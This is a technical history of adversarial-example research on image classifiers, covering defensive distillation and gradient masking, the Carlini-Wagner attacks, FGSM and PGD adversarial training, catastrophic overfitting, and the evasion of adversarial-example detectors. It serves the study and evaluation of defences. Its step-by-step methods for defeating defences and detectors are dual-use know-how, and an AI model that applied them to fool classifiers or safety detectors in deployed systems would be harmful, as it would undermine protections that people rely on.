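The argument about sensitivity holds only if the logits stay the same when $T$ rises, but training changes them. Training loss is low only if the network still gives the correct class a high probability, and at $T = 100$ this requires logits about 100 times larger. The differences in the brackets of the slope formula also grow about a hundredfold, which cancels the division by $T$. Carlini and Wagner found that the mean $L_1$ norm of the logits, the sum of their absolute values, was 5.8 for an undistilled network and 482 for one distilled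 at $T = 100$.

In step 4 the softmax no longer scales down these large logits. Suppose the correct class's logit in an ordinary network is 5 higher than another class's. The other class's probability is then $e^{-5}$, or 0.0067, times that of the correct class. In the distilled network the difference is 500 and the ratio is $e^{-500}$, about $7 \times 10^{-218}$. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, or $e^{-103}$, so the computer stores the other class's probability as exactly 0. If the correct class's logit exceeds every other logit by this much, its own probability becomes exactly 1.

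Each term of the slope formula contains the product of two classes' probabilities, $F_i F_l$. If $i$ and $l$ are different classes, at least one of the probabilities is 0, and if they are the same class, the bracket is 0. Every slope is therefore 0, so an attack that relies on these slopes has no direction in which to change the pixels.

Papernot and colleagues had seen this effect but interpreted it as evidence that distillation had made the network smoother. Using 32-bit arithmetic, they averaged the size of the slopes for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. At $T = 100$ the average was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 images, compared with 8 for the undistilled network.

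But the scale of the logits doesn't affect which one is largest. Dividing all of a distilled network's logits by 100 would leave its adversarial examples unchanged and allow an attacker to compute its gradients normally.

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term gradient masking for defences of this kind, which leave a model without useful gradients but still vulnerable to adversarial examples. Researchers classified several forms of gradient masking in 2018. A similar effect had occurred by accident in 2013, in neural networks that detected malicious PDF files and had gradients too small for an attack to follow.

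An attacker can get round gradient masking without using the defended network's gradients. In a method by Papernot, Jha and colleagues, the attacker has the target network label a few images and trains a substitute network on those labels. The attacker then makes more training images by shifting the existing ones in directions that strongly affect the substitute's output, has the target label them, and retrains the substitute. After several rounds, the attacker runs FGSM on the substitute and feeds the resulting images to the target. Papernot and colleagues tried this on MNIST networks distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. FGSM failed when applied directly to the distilled networks, but the examples made on an undistilled substitute succeeded at every temperature.

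In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), Papernot and McDaniel, two of the defence's inventors, accepted that attackers could evade it. They attributed the failure to gradient masking and proposed a variant, which they tested against adversarial examples made on both undefended and defended substitute models.

### Repairing the saliency attack

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) showed that small changes made the saliency attack work on distilled networks. Their main change was to divide the network's logits by $T$ before the softmax, so that the probabilities and their gradients no longer rounded to zero. They also scored each pixel by subtracting the other classes' gradients from the target's, instead of multiplying them as the original attack did, and found that they could now select pixels one at a time.

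At $T = 100$ the repaired attack produced the chosen class in 96.4 per cent of cases, changing an average of 36.4 pixels. Against an undistilled network it succeeded in 86 per cent of cases and changed 45 pixels. These results remove the evidence that distillation had made the network stronger. They do not show that distillation makes a network weaker, because Carlini and Wagner had adjusted the attack to suit distilled networks, as they point out. To make this adjustment, they needed to know only that the defence enlarges the logits.

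When Papernot and colleagues introduced the saliency attack, they computed its gradients from the logits, because the softmax produced extreme gradients that were less informative. When they tested distillation, however, they used the softmax probabilities, which made the defence look better. They later confirmed using the probabilities to Carlini and Wagner.

Rounding does not explain every failure. The saliency attack also failed on distilled networks when it used the logits. Carlini and Wagner suggest that the attack gives too much weight to the logits of very unlikely classes, which have no effect on the answer, and that distillation magnifies this fault by enlarging the logits. That cannot be the whole explanation, because multiplying every logit by the same number would multiply all the slopes equally, and the attack would still pick the same pixels. FGSM also kept failing after the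 division by $T$, and Carlini and Wagner say they cannot explain why.

Researchers overestimated robustness because of large logits again in later years. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) examined a CIFAR-10 defence from 2019 whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Dividing its logits by a constant was enough to measure its robustness much more accurately. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) still name rounding errors as a main reason attacks based on cross-entropy overestimate robustness. They address this by rescaling the logits for each image according to the gap between the two largest.

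### The $L_2$ attack: a penalty based on logits

Carlini and Wagner's longer paper builds an attack that does not depend on the softmax at all. For an image $x$ and a chosen wrong class $t$, it looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_\delta \ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x + \delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + \delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The first term keeps the change small, and the second is a penalty for not having reached class $t$. Szegedy and colleagues had used the same structure in 2013 with cross-entropy as the penalty. Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties and based their choice on the one that worked best:

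$$f(x') = \max\Big( \max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t, \ -\kappa \Big)$$

The inner part is the lead of the strongest other class over the target, measured in logits. Suppose a distilled network gives a handwritten seven the logits 400 for "seven", 200 for "one" and 100 for "nine", and the attacker wants "one". The penalty starts at 200 and falls as the attack narrows the lead. With $\kappa = 0$, it reaches its minimum of 0 when the logits for "one" and "seven" are equal, and from then on the attack only tries to make the change to the image smaller. With $\kappa = 20$, the penalty keeps falling until "one" leads by 20, so the network misclassifies the image more confidently.

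The formula contains no exponentials, so a large lead cannot round to zero. If distillation multiplies the logits by 100, the penalty grows by the same factor, and the attack can compensate by using a smaller $c$. Croce and Hein point out that extreme rescaling could in principle still cause gradient masking, because the penalty depends on the scale of the logits.

### Why cross-entropy did worse

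On an undefended MNIST network, attacks using cross-entropy always succeeded, but for a random target class their changes to the image were about 25 per cent larger on average than those found with the logit penalty. Three penalties based directly on the softmax probabilities failed about half the time.

Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the constant $c$, which is fixed throughout a search and can balance the two terms only if the slope of the penalty stays roughly constant too. They found that the target's logit changes almost linearly along the line from an image to its adversarial example, so the target's probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the original image and steep at the boundary. They measured an average slope that rose from $2^{-20}$, about a millionth, to a half. To make any progress at the start, the attack needs a $c$ of about a million. Near the boundary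 this $c$ is far too large, so the optimiser moves rapidly towards the target class and does almost nothing to limit the length of the change.

This reasoning fits the penalties that use the probability itself, and for one of them the average $c$ was $10^6$. Carlini and Wagner also apply it to cross-entropy, where it is less convincing. The slope of $-\ln F_t$ with respect to the target's logit has size $1 - F_t$, which is close to 1 at the original image and about a half at the boundary, so the logarithm removes nearly all of the variation. A more likely reason is that cross-entropy keeps falling as the target probability rises, even after the label has changed, whereas the logit penalty with $\kappa = 0$ is then zero. On a distilled network, cross-entropy also suffers from rounding, which stopped the 2013 attack completely. The attack worked once Carlini and Wagner replaced cross-entropy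 with their own penalty.

### Keeping pixels valid and choosing $c$

Every altered pixel value must stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner ensure this by searching over a new variable $w_i$ for each pixel value instead of over $\delta_i$:

$$x_i + \delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big)$$

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the right-hand side lies between 0 and 1, and the optimiser can change $w_i$ freely without producing an invalid image. A $w_i$ of 0 gives 0.5, which is mid-grey, a $w_i$ of 1 gives 0.88, and a $w_i$ of 3 gives 0.998.

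One alternative to tanh is to clip the pixels after each step, but this can interfere with optimisers that carry momentum over from earlier steps. Another is to put the clipping inside the penalty, but then a pixel past its limit has a slope of zero and may get stuck there. In practice, the choice among these methods mattered much less than the choice of penalty. With the logit penalty, clipping after each step gave changes of almost the same average length as tanh did.

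The attack searches for the smallest $c$ that still produces the target class. On MNIST, values below 0.1 rarely worked, while values above 1 always worked but changed the image more. When Carlini and Wagner compared penalties, they ran 20 rounds of binary search over $c$, with 10,000 optimisation steps in each. This takes up to 200,000 gradient calculations per image, compared with one for FGSM.

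Carlini and Wagner used Adam, a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each variable according to its recent gradients. Ordinary gradient descent found equally good solutions but took much longer. Either method can end in a local minimum, where every small move makes the objective worse although a better solution exists elsewhere. The attack therefore restarts from several random points near the original image, no further away than the best adversarial example so far.

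Image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so Carlini and Wagner's attack ends by rounding each value to the nearest whole number. Its changes are so small that rounding can undo them, whereas rounding rarely matters for FGSM with a budget of 0.1. If rounding does undo the changes, the attack adjusts one pixel value at a time until the network misclassifies the image again. This repair never failed in their tests.

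### The $L_0$ and $L_\infty$ versions

Gradient descent cannot minimise the number of changed pixels directly, because that number changes in whole steps and has no useful slope. The $L_0$ attack therefore first runs the $L_2$ attack with every pixel free to change. For each pixel, it multiplies the change by the slope of the penalty to estimate how much that pixel contributed to the result. It fixes the least useful pixel at its original value and runs the $L_2$ attack again on the rest. It repeats this until the $L_2$ attack fails, then returns the result of the last successful round. The saliency attack instead starts with no changed pixels and adds them.

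The $L_\infty$ distance causes a different problem because it measures only the largest change to any pixel value. If one value has changed by 0.5 and another by 0.499, gradient descent reduces the first but may let the second grow past it, then does the reverse, making little progress. Carlini and Wagner replace the distance with a penalty on every change larger than a threshold $\tau$, which starts at 1. Whenever the attack succeeds with all changes below $\tau$, it multiplies $\tau$ by 0.9 and tries again.

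### Results on undefended networks

Carlini and Wagner compared their attacks with the older ones on 1,000 test images from each data set. The table shows the results for a random target class. Each cell gives the average size of the successful changes, followed by the success rate.

| Attack | Norm | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency attack using logits | $L_0$ | 56 (100%) | 58 (100%) |
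| Carlini and Wagner | $L_0$ | 16 (100%) | 13 (100%) |
| Carlini and Wagner | $L_2$ | 1.76 (100%) | 0.33 (100%) |
| FGSM | $L_\infty$ | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) |
| Iterative gradient sign | $L_\infty$ | 0.19 (100%) | 0.014 (100%) |
| Carlini and Wagner | $L_\infty$ | 0.16 (100%) | 0.013 (100%) |

Carlini and Wagner let FGSM change MNIST digits by any amount, but for 58 per cent of them, no distance along its single direction produced the target class. For the hardest target class, it failed on every digit. The iterative version, which takes many small FGSM steps, always succeeded, and its changes were only slightly larger than those of the new $L_\infty$ attack. Most of the improvement in that norm therefore came from recalculating the gradient rather than from the new penalty.

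The advantage was clearer in the other norms. DeepFool cannot target a particular class, so the fair comparison is with Carlini and Wagner's $L_2$ attack on the easiest wrong class. DeepFool's average change was 2.11 on MNIST and 0.85 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.36 and 0.17 for their attack. The CIFAR-10 network would therefore have looked five times as robust when measured with DeepFool as when measured with their attack.

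On ImageNet, FGSM produced a random target class for only 2 per cent of pictures, while the new attacks succeeded on all of them. The $L_\infty$ attack needed an average change of 0.004 when any wrong class would do, 0.006 for a random class and 0.01 for the least likely class, which is still less than three steps on the 256-level pixel scale. Carlini and Wagner say that they could give a picture any label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value, a change of 0.004, but given these averages, the claim can hold only for some pictures and classes.

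### Results on distilled networks

Carlini and Wagner then trained distilled networks with the original design and a temperature of 100. The older attacks failed on them, as Papernot and colleagues had reported. The new attacks succeeded every time in all three norms, with these average changes for a random target class:

| Norm | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, distilled |
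|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| $L_2$ | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| $L_\infty$ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. This fairly describes the MNIST results, where the $L_2$ distance rose by a quarter. On CIFAR-10 it rose by about 80 per cent, which is more than the "slightly worse" performance they describe. But the undefended network was so fragile that this gave little protection. An $L_2$ change of 0.60 over 3,072 values moves a typical value by less than three levels out of 256.

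They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. As the temperature rose, the saliency attack's success fell quickly, just as in the original experiments. But the average change that the $L_2$ attack needed had a correlation of only −0.05 with temperature. A higher temperature therefore made the older attack fail more often without moving adversarial examples further from the original images.

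### Transferring high-confidence examples

An attacker can also make adversarial examples on an ordinary network, without using the defended network's gradients. The experiments of 2013 had shown that the smallest possible change often fails to transfer to another network, but the parameter $\kappa$ lets the attacker push the image further past the ordinary network's boundary. A larger $\kappa$ makes the target class outscore the others by a wider margin on that network, which requires a larger change to the image.

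Carlini and Wagner first tried this with two undefended MNIST networks, each trained on half of the data. The share of examples that transferred rose steadily with $\kappa$ and came close to 100 per cent at $\kappa = 20$. When they replaced the second network with a distilled one, the transfer rate reached 100 per cent only at $\kappa = 40$, so distillation made transfer harder but did not prevent it.

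This attack treats the defended network as a black box, so it works even if the defence removes every gradient. Papernot and colleagues' substitute attack has the same advantage, but Carlini and Wagner's attacker can also choose how confident the mistake should be, and can keep raising $\kappa$ if the first examples fail.

### Two checks for new defences

Carlini and Wagner asked anyone who proposes a defence to test it in two ways. The first is to attack the defended model directly with a powerful attack, preferably their $L_2$ attack, because they expected any defence that stops it to stop their other two attacks as well. The second is to make high-confidence adversarial examples on an undefended model and show that they do not transfer to the defended one. This should expose a defence that might pass the first test merely by hiding its gradients.

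The standard for a powerful attack has changed since then. *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, compared 102 implementations in 815 experiments. No implementation matched the best known result in every case, which suggests that a thorough test should combine several.

In the short paper, Carlini and Wagner also urge designers to find out why any attack fails on their defence and whether a small modification would make it work. The saliency attack was never guaranteed to find the best change to an input, so its failure was weak evidence that no small change would fool the network. Anyone who had looked into the cause would have found probabilities rounded to zero, and dividing the logits by 100 would have shown that the adversarial examples still existed.

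Passing both checks would not prove that a model is robust. Carlini and Wagner described the alternative, proving a lower bound on robustness, as sound but "substantially more difficult to implement in practice", and noted that every attempt so far had relied on approximations.

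## 2016 to 2018: adversarial training against one-step and many-step attacks

Adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples made against its current weights, became practical with FGSM. In the 2014 experiments in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, training minimised the average of two losses, one on the original image and one on its FGSM version:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, J(x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, J(x_{\text{FGSM}}, y)$$

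With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, adversarial training cut a maxout network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training on random changes of the same size left it at 86.2 per cent, so the direction of the changes mattered. The error rate on ordinary digits also fell, from 0.94 to 0.84 per cent, and to 0.78 per cent in a larger network.

The figure of 17.9 per cent was misleading because it counted only the adversarial examples that a single FGSM step could find. In the same experiment, FGSM examples made for the original network fooled the new one 19.6 per cent of the time, more often than examples made with the new network's own gradients. A white-box attacker can use either set, so the true error rate was at least 19.6 per cent. The new network's own gradients had become less useful for finding adversarial examples than the original network's. The DeepFool tests by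 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues in 2015 suggested the same problem.

### Many small steps, and photographs of prints

In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin and colleagues strengthened FGSM by repeating it with small steps:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{k+1} = \text{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_k + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k, y))\big)$$

Clipping keeps every pixel value valid and within $\epsilon$ of its original value. Each step changes a pixel value by one level out of 256, and with $\epsilon$ set to 16 levels, the attack could take 20 steps. A second version of the attack tries to make the model predict the class it rated least likely for the original image.

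They then tested whether adversarial examples still work outside a computer. They printed ImageNet pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone under normal indoor lighting, cropped the pictures automatically and gave them to Inception v3. The table shows the results for a budget of 16 levels, with 102 randomly chosen pictures per attack. The last column gives the share of successful attacks that photographing undid.

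| Attack | Accuracy on files | Accuracy on photographs | Attacks undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The attack that fooled the network most often with image files fooled it least often once the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks depend on subtle patterns of pixel values, which printing and photographing destroy. An attacker could also choose pictures in advance. When the researchers kept only pictures that the network confidently misclassified after FGSM had altered them, about 95 per cent of the photographs still fooled it.

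*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) points out that the earlier prints were flat, that the camera faced them almost straight on, and that any wrong answer counted as a success. It extends physical attacks to 3D-printed objects.

### ImageNet and label leaking

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues next applied adversarial training to ImageNet, using 50 machines. They replaced half of each batch of training images with one-step examples aimed at the least likely class. They drew a new budget at random for each example, because networks trained with one fixed budget became robust only to that budget. On one-step examples with a budget of 16 levels, accuracy rose from 29.5 to 73.9 per cent, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell only from 78.4 to 77.6 per cent.

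Almost none of this robustness held against the many-step version of the same attack. With the same limit on perturbation size, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 1.5 per cent, compared with 0.7 per cent for a network with ordinary training. The researchers also tried training on many-step examples, but this took a lot of computation and brought no benefit. They thought much larger networks might be necessary.

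A network trained with plain FGSM was unexpectedly more accurate on attacked pictures than on unaltered ones. It correctly classified 88.7 per cent of pictures that FGSM had changed by 8 levels, but only 76.6 per cent of unaltered pictures. Kurakin and colleagues called this effect label leaking, and attributed it to FGSM's use of the correct label to compute its change. A linear classifier trained on FGSM versions of 3s and 7s, for example, could learn to recognise the two opposite patterns that the attack adds and ignore the digits.

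The effect disappeared when they used attacks that do not need the correct label, and they recommended those for testing. They also re-examined the 2014 maxout network and found that it leaked at most 79 labels in 10,000 digits. Label leaking therefore explains very little of the apparent improvement from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports that accuracy rose under attack even when the attack did not use the correct label. For some perturbation sizes, the gradients at an image and at its altered version pointed in slightly opposite directions, so a step meant to raise the loss could lower it. This suggests that training had changed the shape of the loss around each image.

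### Training that spoils the attack

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained how this can happen. One-step training rewards a network for having a low loss at the point FGSM reaches. The network can achieve this either by being robust to every change within the budget or by having a loss surface on which FGSM steps in the wrong direction.

Suppose an attacker may brighten or darken one pixel by up to 0.1. Darkening it by 0.1 raises the loss to 3, while brightening it leaves the loss near zero. Now suppose training adds a tiny ripple to the loss, so that within 0.001 of the pixel's original value the loss rises slightly with brightness. FGSM uses the slope at the original value, so it brightens the pixel by 0.1 and fails, even though darkening it by 0.1 would still produce an adversarial example.

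To get away from the misleading gradient at the original image, Tramèr and colleagues use half the perturbation budget to move every pixel up or down at random, then compute the gradient and use the other half to follow it. Against Kurakin and colleagues' adversarially trained Inception v3, adding the random step raised the error rate of the one-step attack from 26.6 to 64.8 per cent, even though the two moves cancel out in about half the pixels. An attack that took two gradient steps reached only 58.3 per cent, so a random direction was more useful for the first step than the gradient.

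This is a form of gradient masking, but the gradients had not rounded to zero as they had in defensive distillation. They were larger on average than in the undefended network but pointed in directions that were unhelpful to the attacker. The average cosine similarity between the one-step and many-step changes was 0.02, compared with 0.13 before adversarial training.

Kurakin and colleagues had hoped that their adversarially trained network would at least resist black-box attacks, because many-step examples transferred poorly between models. But one-step examples transfer better. Those made on an undefended Inception v4 gave the network an error rate of 36.3 per cent, about ten points higher than those made using the network's own gradients.

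Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training as a remedy. It takes some of the adversarial examples from other networks with fixed weights, so training cannot weaken those examples. They tested it on Inception ResNet v2 with attacks transferred from networks not used in training. The strongest of these attacks caused an error rate of 27.0 per cent, compared with 34.5 per cent after one-step adversarial training and 44.4 per cent after ordinary training. White-box attacks with many steps or a random first step remained about as effective as before.

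Their network came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition between attacks and defences, and most of the top entries in the final round built on it. The competition ranked defences by their average accuracy over all attacks, which hid serious weaknesses. The winning defence averaged 95.3 per cent but fell to 11.8 per cent against some attacks.

### Minimising the highest loss

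Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began from the goal that adversarial training should achieve. They combined the attacker's problem and the trainer's into one:

$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ \text{loss}(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner problem is to find the highest loss around each image, and the outer problem is to make that loss small on average. If the highest cross-entropy loss around an image is below 0.69, the correct class always has a probability above a half, so no attack within the budget can succeed. Solving the inner problem exactly could therefore prove robustness, but running an attack on a deep network cannot prove it.

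To approximate the highest loss, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which adds a random start to the iterative attack of 2016:

1. Add a random number between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ to every pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the image back into the allowed region. For an $L_\infty$ budget, this means setting any value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original to the nearest permitted value.
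5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times.

With a budget of 8 and a step of 2, a random start might move a pixel from 100 to 105. If the slope is positive, the pixel moves to 107, then to 109, and the projection returns it to 108. If changes elsewhere in the image have since made the pixel's slope negative, the next step moves it to 106. FGSM would have moved the pixel from 100 to 108 in one step, with no chance to correct the direction.

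Training updates the network's weights using only the images that PGD produces. Danskin's theorem, a standard result in optimisation, supports this if the loss is smooth and PGD finds the exact worst change to an image. The gradient of the loss at the changed image then also indicates how to lower the highest loss. Neither condition holds for these networks, so Mądry and colleagues rely instead on the observation that the loss on PGD examples fell steadily throughout training.

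### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

On MNIST they trained with $\epsilon = 0.3$ and 40 PGD steps of size 0.01. The network classified 98.8 per cent of unaltered digits correctly. Its accuracy fell to 93.2 per cent against one 40-step run of PGD, and to 89.3 per cent against the best of 20 runs of 100 steps each. The longer attack may have done better partly because 40 steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by only 0.4, while its permitted range is 0.6 wide.

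On CIFAR-10, the attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 of the 256 levels. During training, it took seven steps of 2 levels each. The table compares three ways of training the same wide network.

| Trained on | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

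Anyone who tested only with FGSM would have picked the network in the second row, which had no robustness to PGD. Its accuracy was higher on FGSM examples than on clean images, as in label leaking. Only the PGD-trained network had substantial accuracy under PGD, and it still failed on more than half of the images.

Network size also affected the results. A narrower CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD examples reached 79.4 per cent on unaltered images and 43.7 per cent against 20-step PGD. Very small MNIST networks trained on PGD examples gave the same answer for every digit, although ordinary training on the same designs worked. Mądry and colleagues explain that a decision boundary must bend more to avoid the whole region of permitted changes around each image than to avoid the image alone.

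### How far PGD can stand in for other attacks

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one based only on gradients of the loss, would find much higher losses than PGD does. If so, a network that resists PGD should resist all first-order attacks. For each of five test images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the permitted region, but their losses were very similar and none was unusually high. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 46.8 per cent against an attack using Carlini and Wagner's loss function, about the same as against ordinary PGD.

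The 100,000 runs are good evidence that restarting PGD rarely changes the result. They are weaker evidence about other methods, because they all followed the same rule and could all have missed the same narrow peak. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out isolated points with a much higher loss. They compare their position with cryptography, where a system need only resist attackers with limited computing power. But they assume an attacker who uses only gradients, and a real attacker might use other methods.

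Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, checked PGD against an exact calculation on MNIST networks small enough to make this possible. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, a PGD-trained network had 97.66 per cent accuracy under PGD and 96.7 per cent proven accuracy, so PGD had missed adversarial examples for about one digit in a hundred. The exact calculation was too large to finish at $\epsilon = 0.3$, the budget used in training.

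### Training time and the return of FGSM

Seven-step PGD requires seven extra gradient calculations for every training image. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 recipe would have taken 4,966 minutes, or about 83 hours, on the graphics card that Wong and colleagues used. Much of that time was due to other parts of the training procedure. With a better learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, PGD training reached 45 per cent robust accuracy in 17 minutes.

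Wong and colleagues cut adversarial training time to six minutes with FGSM. They started each attack from a random point, took one step of $1.25\epsilon$ and clipped the result to the budget. At a budget of 8 levels, a network trained this way had a robust accuracy of 46 per cent under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, compared with zero for a network trained without the random start.

They named the failure catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to many-step attacks during training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed one case on CIFAR-10. Around the 23rd pass through the training data, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1 per cent to zero, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5 to 86.7 per cent. Gradient alignment, the cosine similarity between the gradients at an image and at a random point within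 the budget, fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single pass. The loss around each image had been nearly linear, which suited FGSM, but it abruptly changed to the kind of surface that Tramèr and colleagues had described.

Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every PGD change to either $\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, which removed much of the variety, and training worked just as well. They argue that the random start helps because it shortens the average change, and a straight line approximates the loss better over a short distance. Plain FGSM with a step of 7 levels instead of 8 gave almost the same robust accuracy as the random start. The random start also stopped working when the budget reached 10 levels.

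The failure can also occur in shallow networks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it with a single layer of four filters, one of which had become an edge detector that amplifies noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. For deep networks, they added a penalty for low alignment, which prevented the collapse but made training take about three times as long as plain FGSM training. Catastrophic overfitting is still a research problem. *SORA* (2026) reviews remedies including added noise and adaptive step sizes, and *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the failure to a network learning a hidden trigger.

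PGD training has a milder problem called robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images declines gradually as training continues. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) links both kinds of overfitting to the loss of features that several classes share.

### Lower accuracy and changes outside the budget

In 2014, adversarial training had made a network slightly more accurate on ordinary digits. PGD training, however, lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 95.2 to 87.3 per cent.

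The protection also depends on the kind of change used in training. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network lost accuracy sharply soon after the budget passed 0.3. They found that its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, and that each of the three ignored pixels below some brightness. This works well on MNIST, where most pixels are pure black or white, but helps little with photographs.

Tramèr and colleagues got a similar result without adversarial training, by rounding every pixel to black or white before an ordinary network classified the digit. The error rate under a many-step attack with $\epsilon = 0.3$ was then at most 11.4 per cent. Only about 6 per cent of the pixels in a typical digit are grey enough for such a change to flip them. But that is still about 47 pixels, and rounding leaves an attacker without a useful gradient, so a better attack might cause more errors.

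They then rotated the digits by 20 degrees before the attack. Both the rounding network and Mądry and colleagues' network had classified over 95 per cent of the rotated digits correctly, but under attack their accuracy fell to 65 per cent. When they also flipped five random pixels, accuracy fell below 50 per cent.

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that robustness to small $L_\infty$ changes can conflict with robustness to small rotations and shifts. In its simplified two-class task, one input value is a reliable guide to the class and many others are weak guides. A classifier can resist small $L_\infty$ changes by relying on the strong value, but a shift of a few pixels moves that value to another position and hides it among the weak ones. For this task, the two kinds of robustness are almost mutually exclusive however the classifier is trained,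 so training on rotated images cannot fully provide both.

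## 2017 and 2018: broken detectors and defences that hid their gradients

A classifier that mislabels adversarial examples could still be safe to use if a separate detector rejected them. Several groups tried to build such detectors in 2016 and 2017, since nobody had found a reliable way to classify adversarial examples correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detection methods from the first seven papers on the subject and evaded them all.

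The ten methods use five ideas:

- A second network (three methods). One method gives the classifier an extra class for adversarial examples. Another trains a separate network to tell altered images from natural ones. The third attaches a detecting network to the classifier's inner layers.
- Principal components (three methods). Principal component analysis describes each image as a mixture of fixed patterns, in order of how much natural images vary along them. One method looks for unusual amounts of the last patterns, one lets the classifier see only the first few, and one analyses the outputs of inner layers in this way.
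- Distribution tests (two methods). One compares a whole set of images with a set of natural ones. The other measures how closely the network's internal response to an image matches its responses to training images of the same class.
- Dropout randomness (one method). The detector runs the image through the network many times, switching off random units each time, and rejects it if the answers vary.
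- Blurring (one method). The defence replaces each pixel with the average of the 3 by 3 patch around it before classifying the image.

### Three levels of attacker knowledge

A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know there is a detector and makes adversarial examples for the classifier alone. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and all its parameters. A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. This attacker trains a copy on other data, attacks the copy, and relies on the resulting examples transferring to the original.

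Even against the zero-knowledge attacker, six of the ten methods did much worse than their inventors had reported, mostly because of the choice of attack. The detector on the inner layers, for example, caught 99 per cent of adversarial examples from FGSM or the saliency attack. Against Carlini and Wagner's $L_2$ attack it caught 81 per cent and also rejected 28 per cent of natural images. That many false alarms would make it of little use even if nobody tried to evade it.

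### Adding the detector to the loss

A perfect-knowledge attacker has to fool the classifier and the detector with the same image. Carlini and Wagner did this by merging the two networks into one. Let $Z_F$ be the classifier's logits for its $N$ classes, and let $Z_D$ be the detector's score, which is positive if it would reject the image. The merged network $G$ keeps the classifier's $N$ logits as they are and adds one more, for an extra class called "adversarial":

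$$G(x)_{N+1} = \big(1 + Z_D(x)\big)\, \max_j Z_F(x)_j$$

Suppose the classifier's logits are 4, 2 and 1. If the detector's score is 0.5, the extra logit is $1.5 \times 4 = 6$, which is the largest, so the merged network outputs "adversarial". If the score is −0.5, the extra logit is 2, so the merged network outputs the classifier's top class. This construction requires the largest classifier logit to be positive. The attacker then runs the $L_2$ attack on $G$ with an ordinary class as the target, so any successful example fools both the classifier and the detector.

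The multiplication keeps the extra logit on roughly the same scale as the others, so a single value of the $L_2$ attack's constant $c$ can work throughout the search.

For detectors that don't fit this mould, the attacker can add a separate penalty. The kernel density detector computes a likelihood, $\text{KDE}(x)$, which is high if the last hidden layer responds to $x$ as it does to training images of the same class, and it rejects images with a low one. The attack on it minimises

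$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c\,\big(\ell(x') + \max(-\log \text{KDE}(x') - m, \ 0)\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the usual penalty for not reaching the target class and $m$ is the median of $-\log \text{KDE}$ over the training images. The second penalty vanishes once the altered image looks at least as typical as half of the training set.

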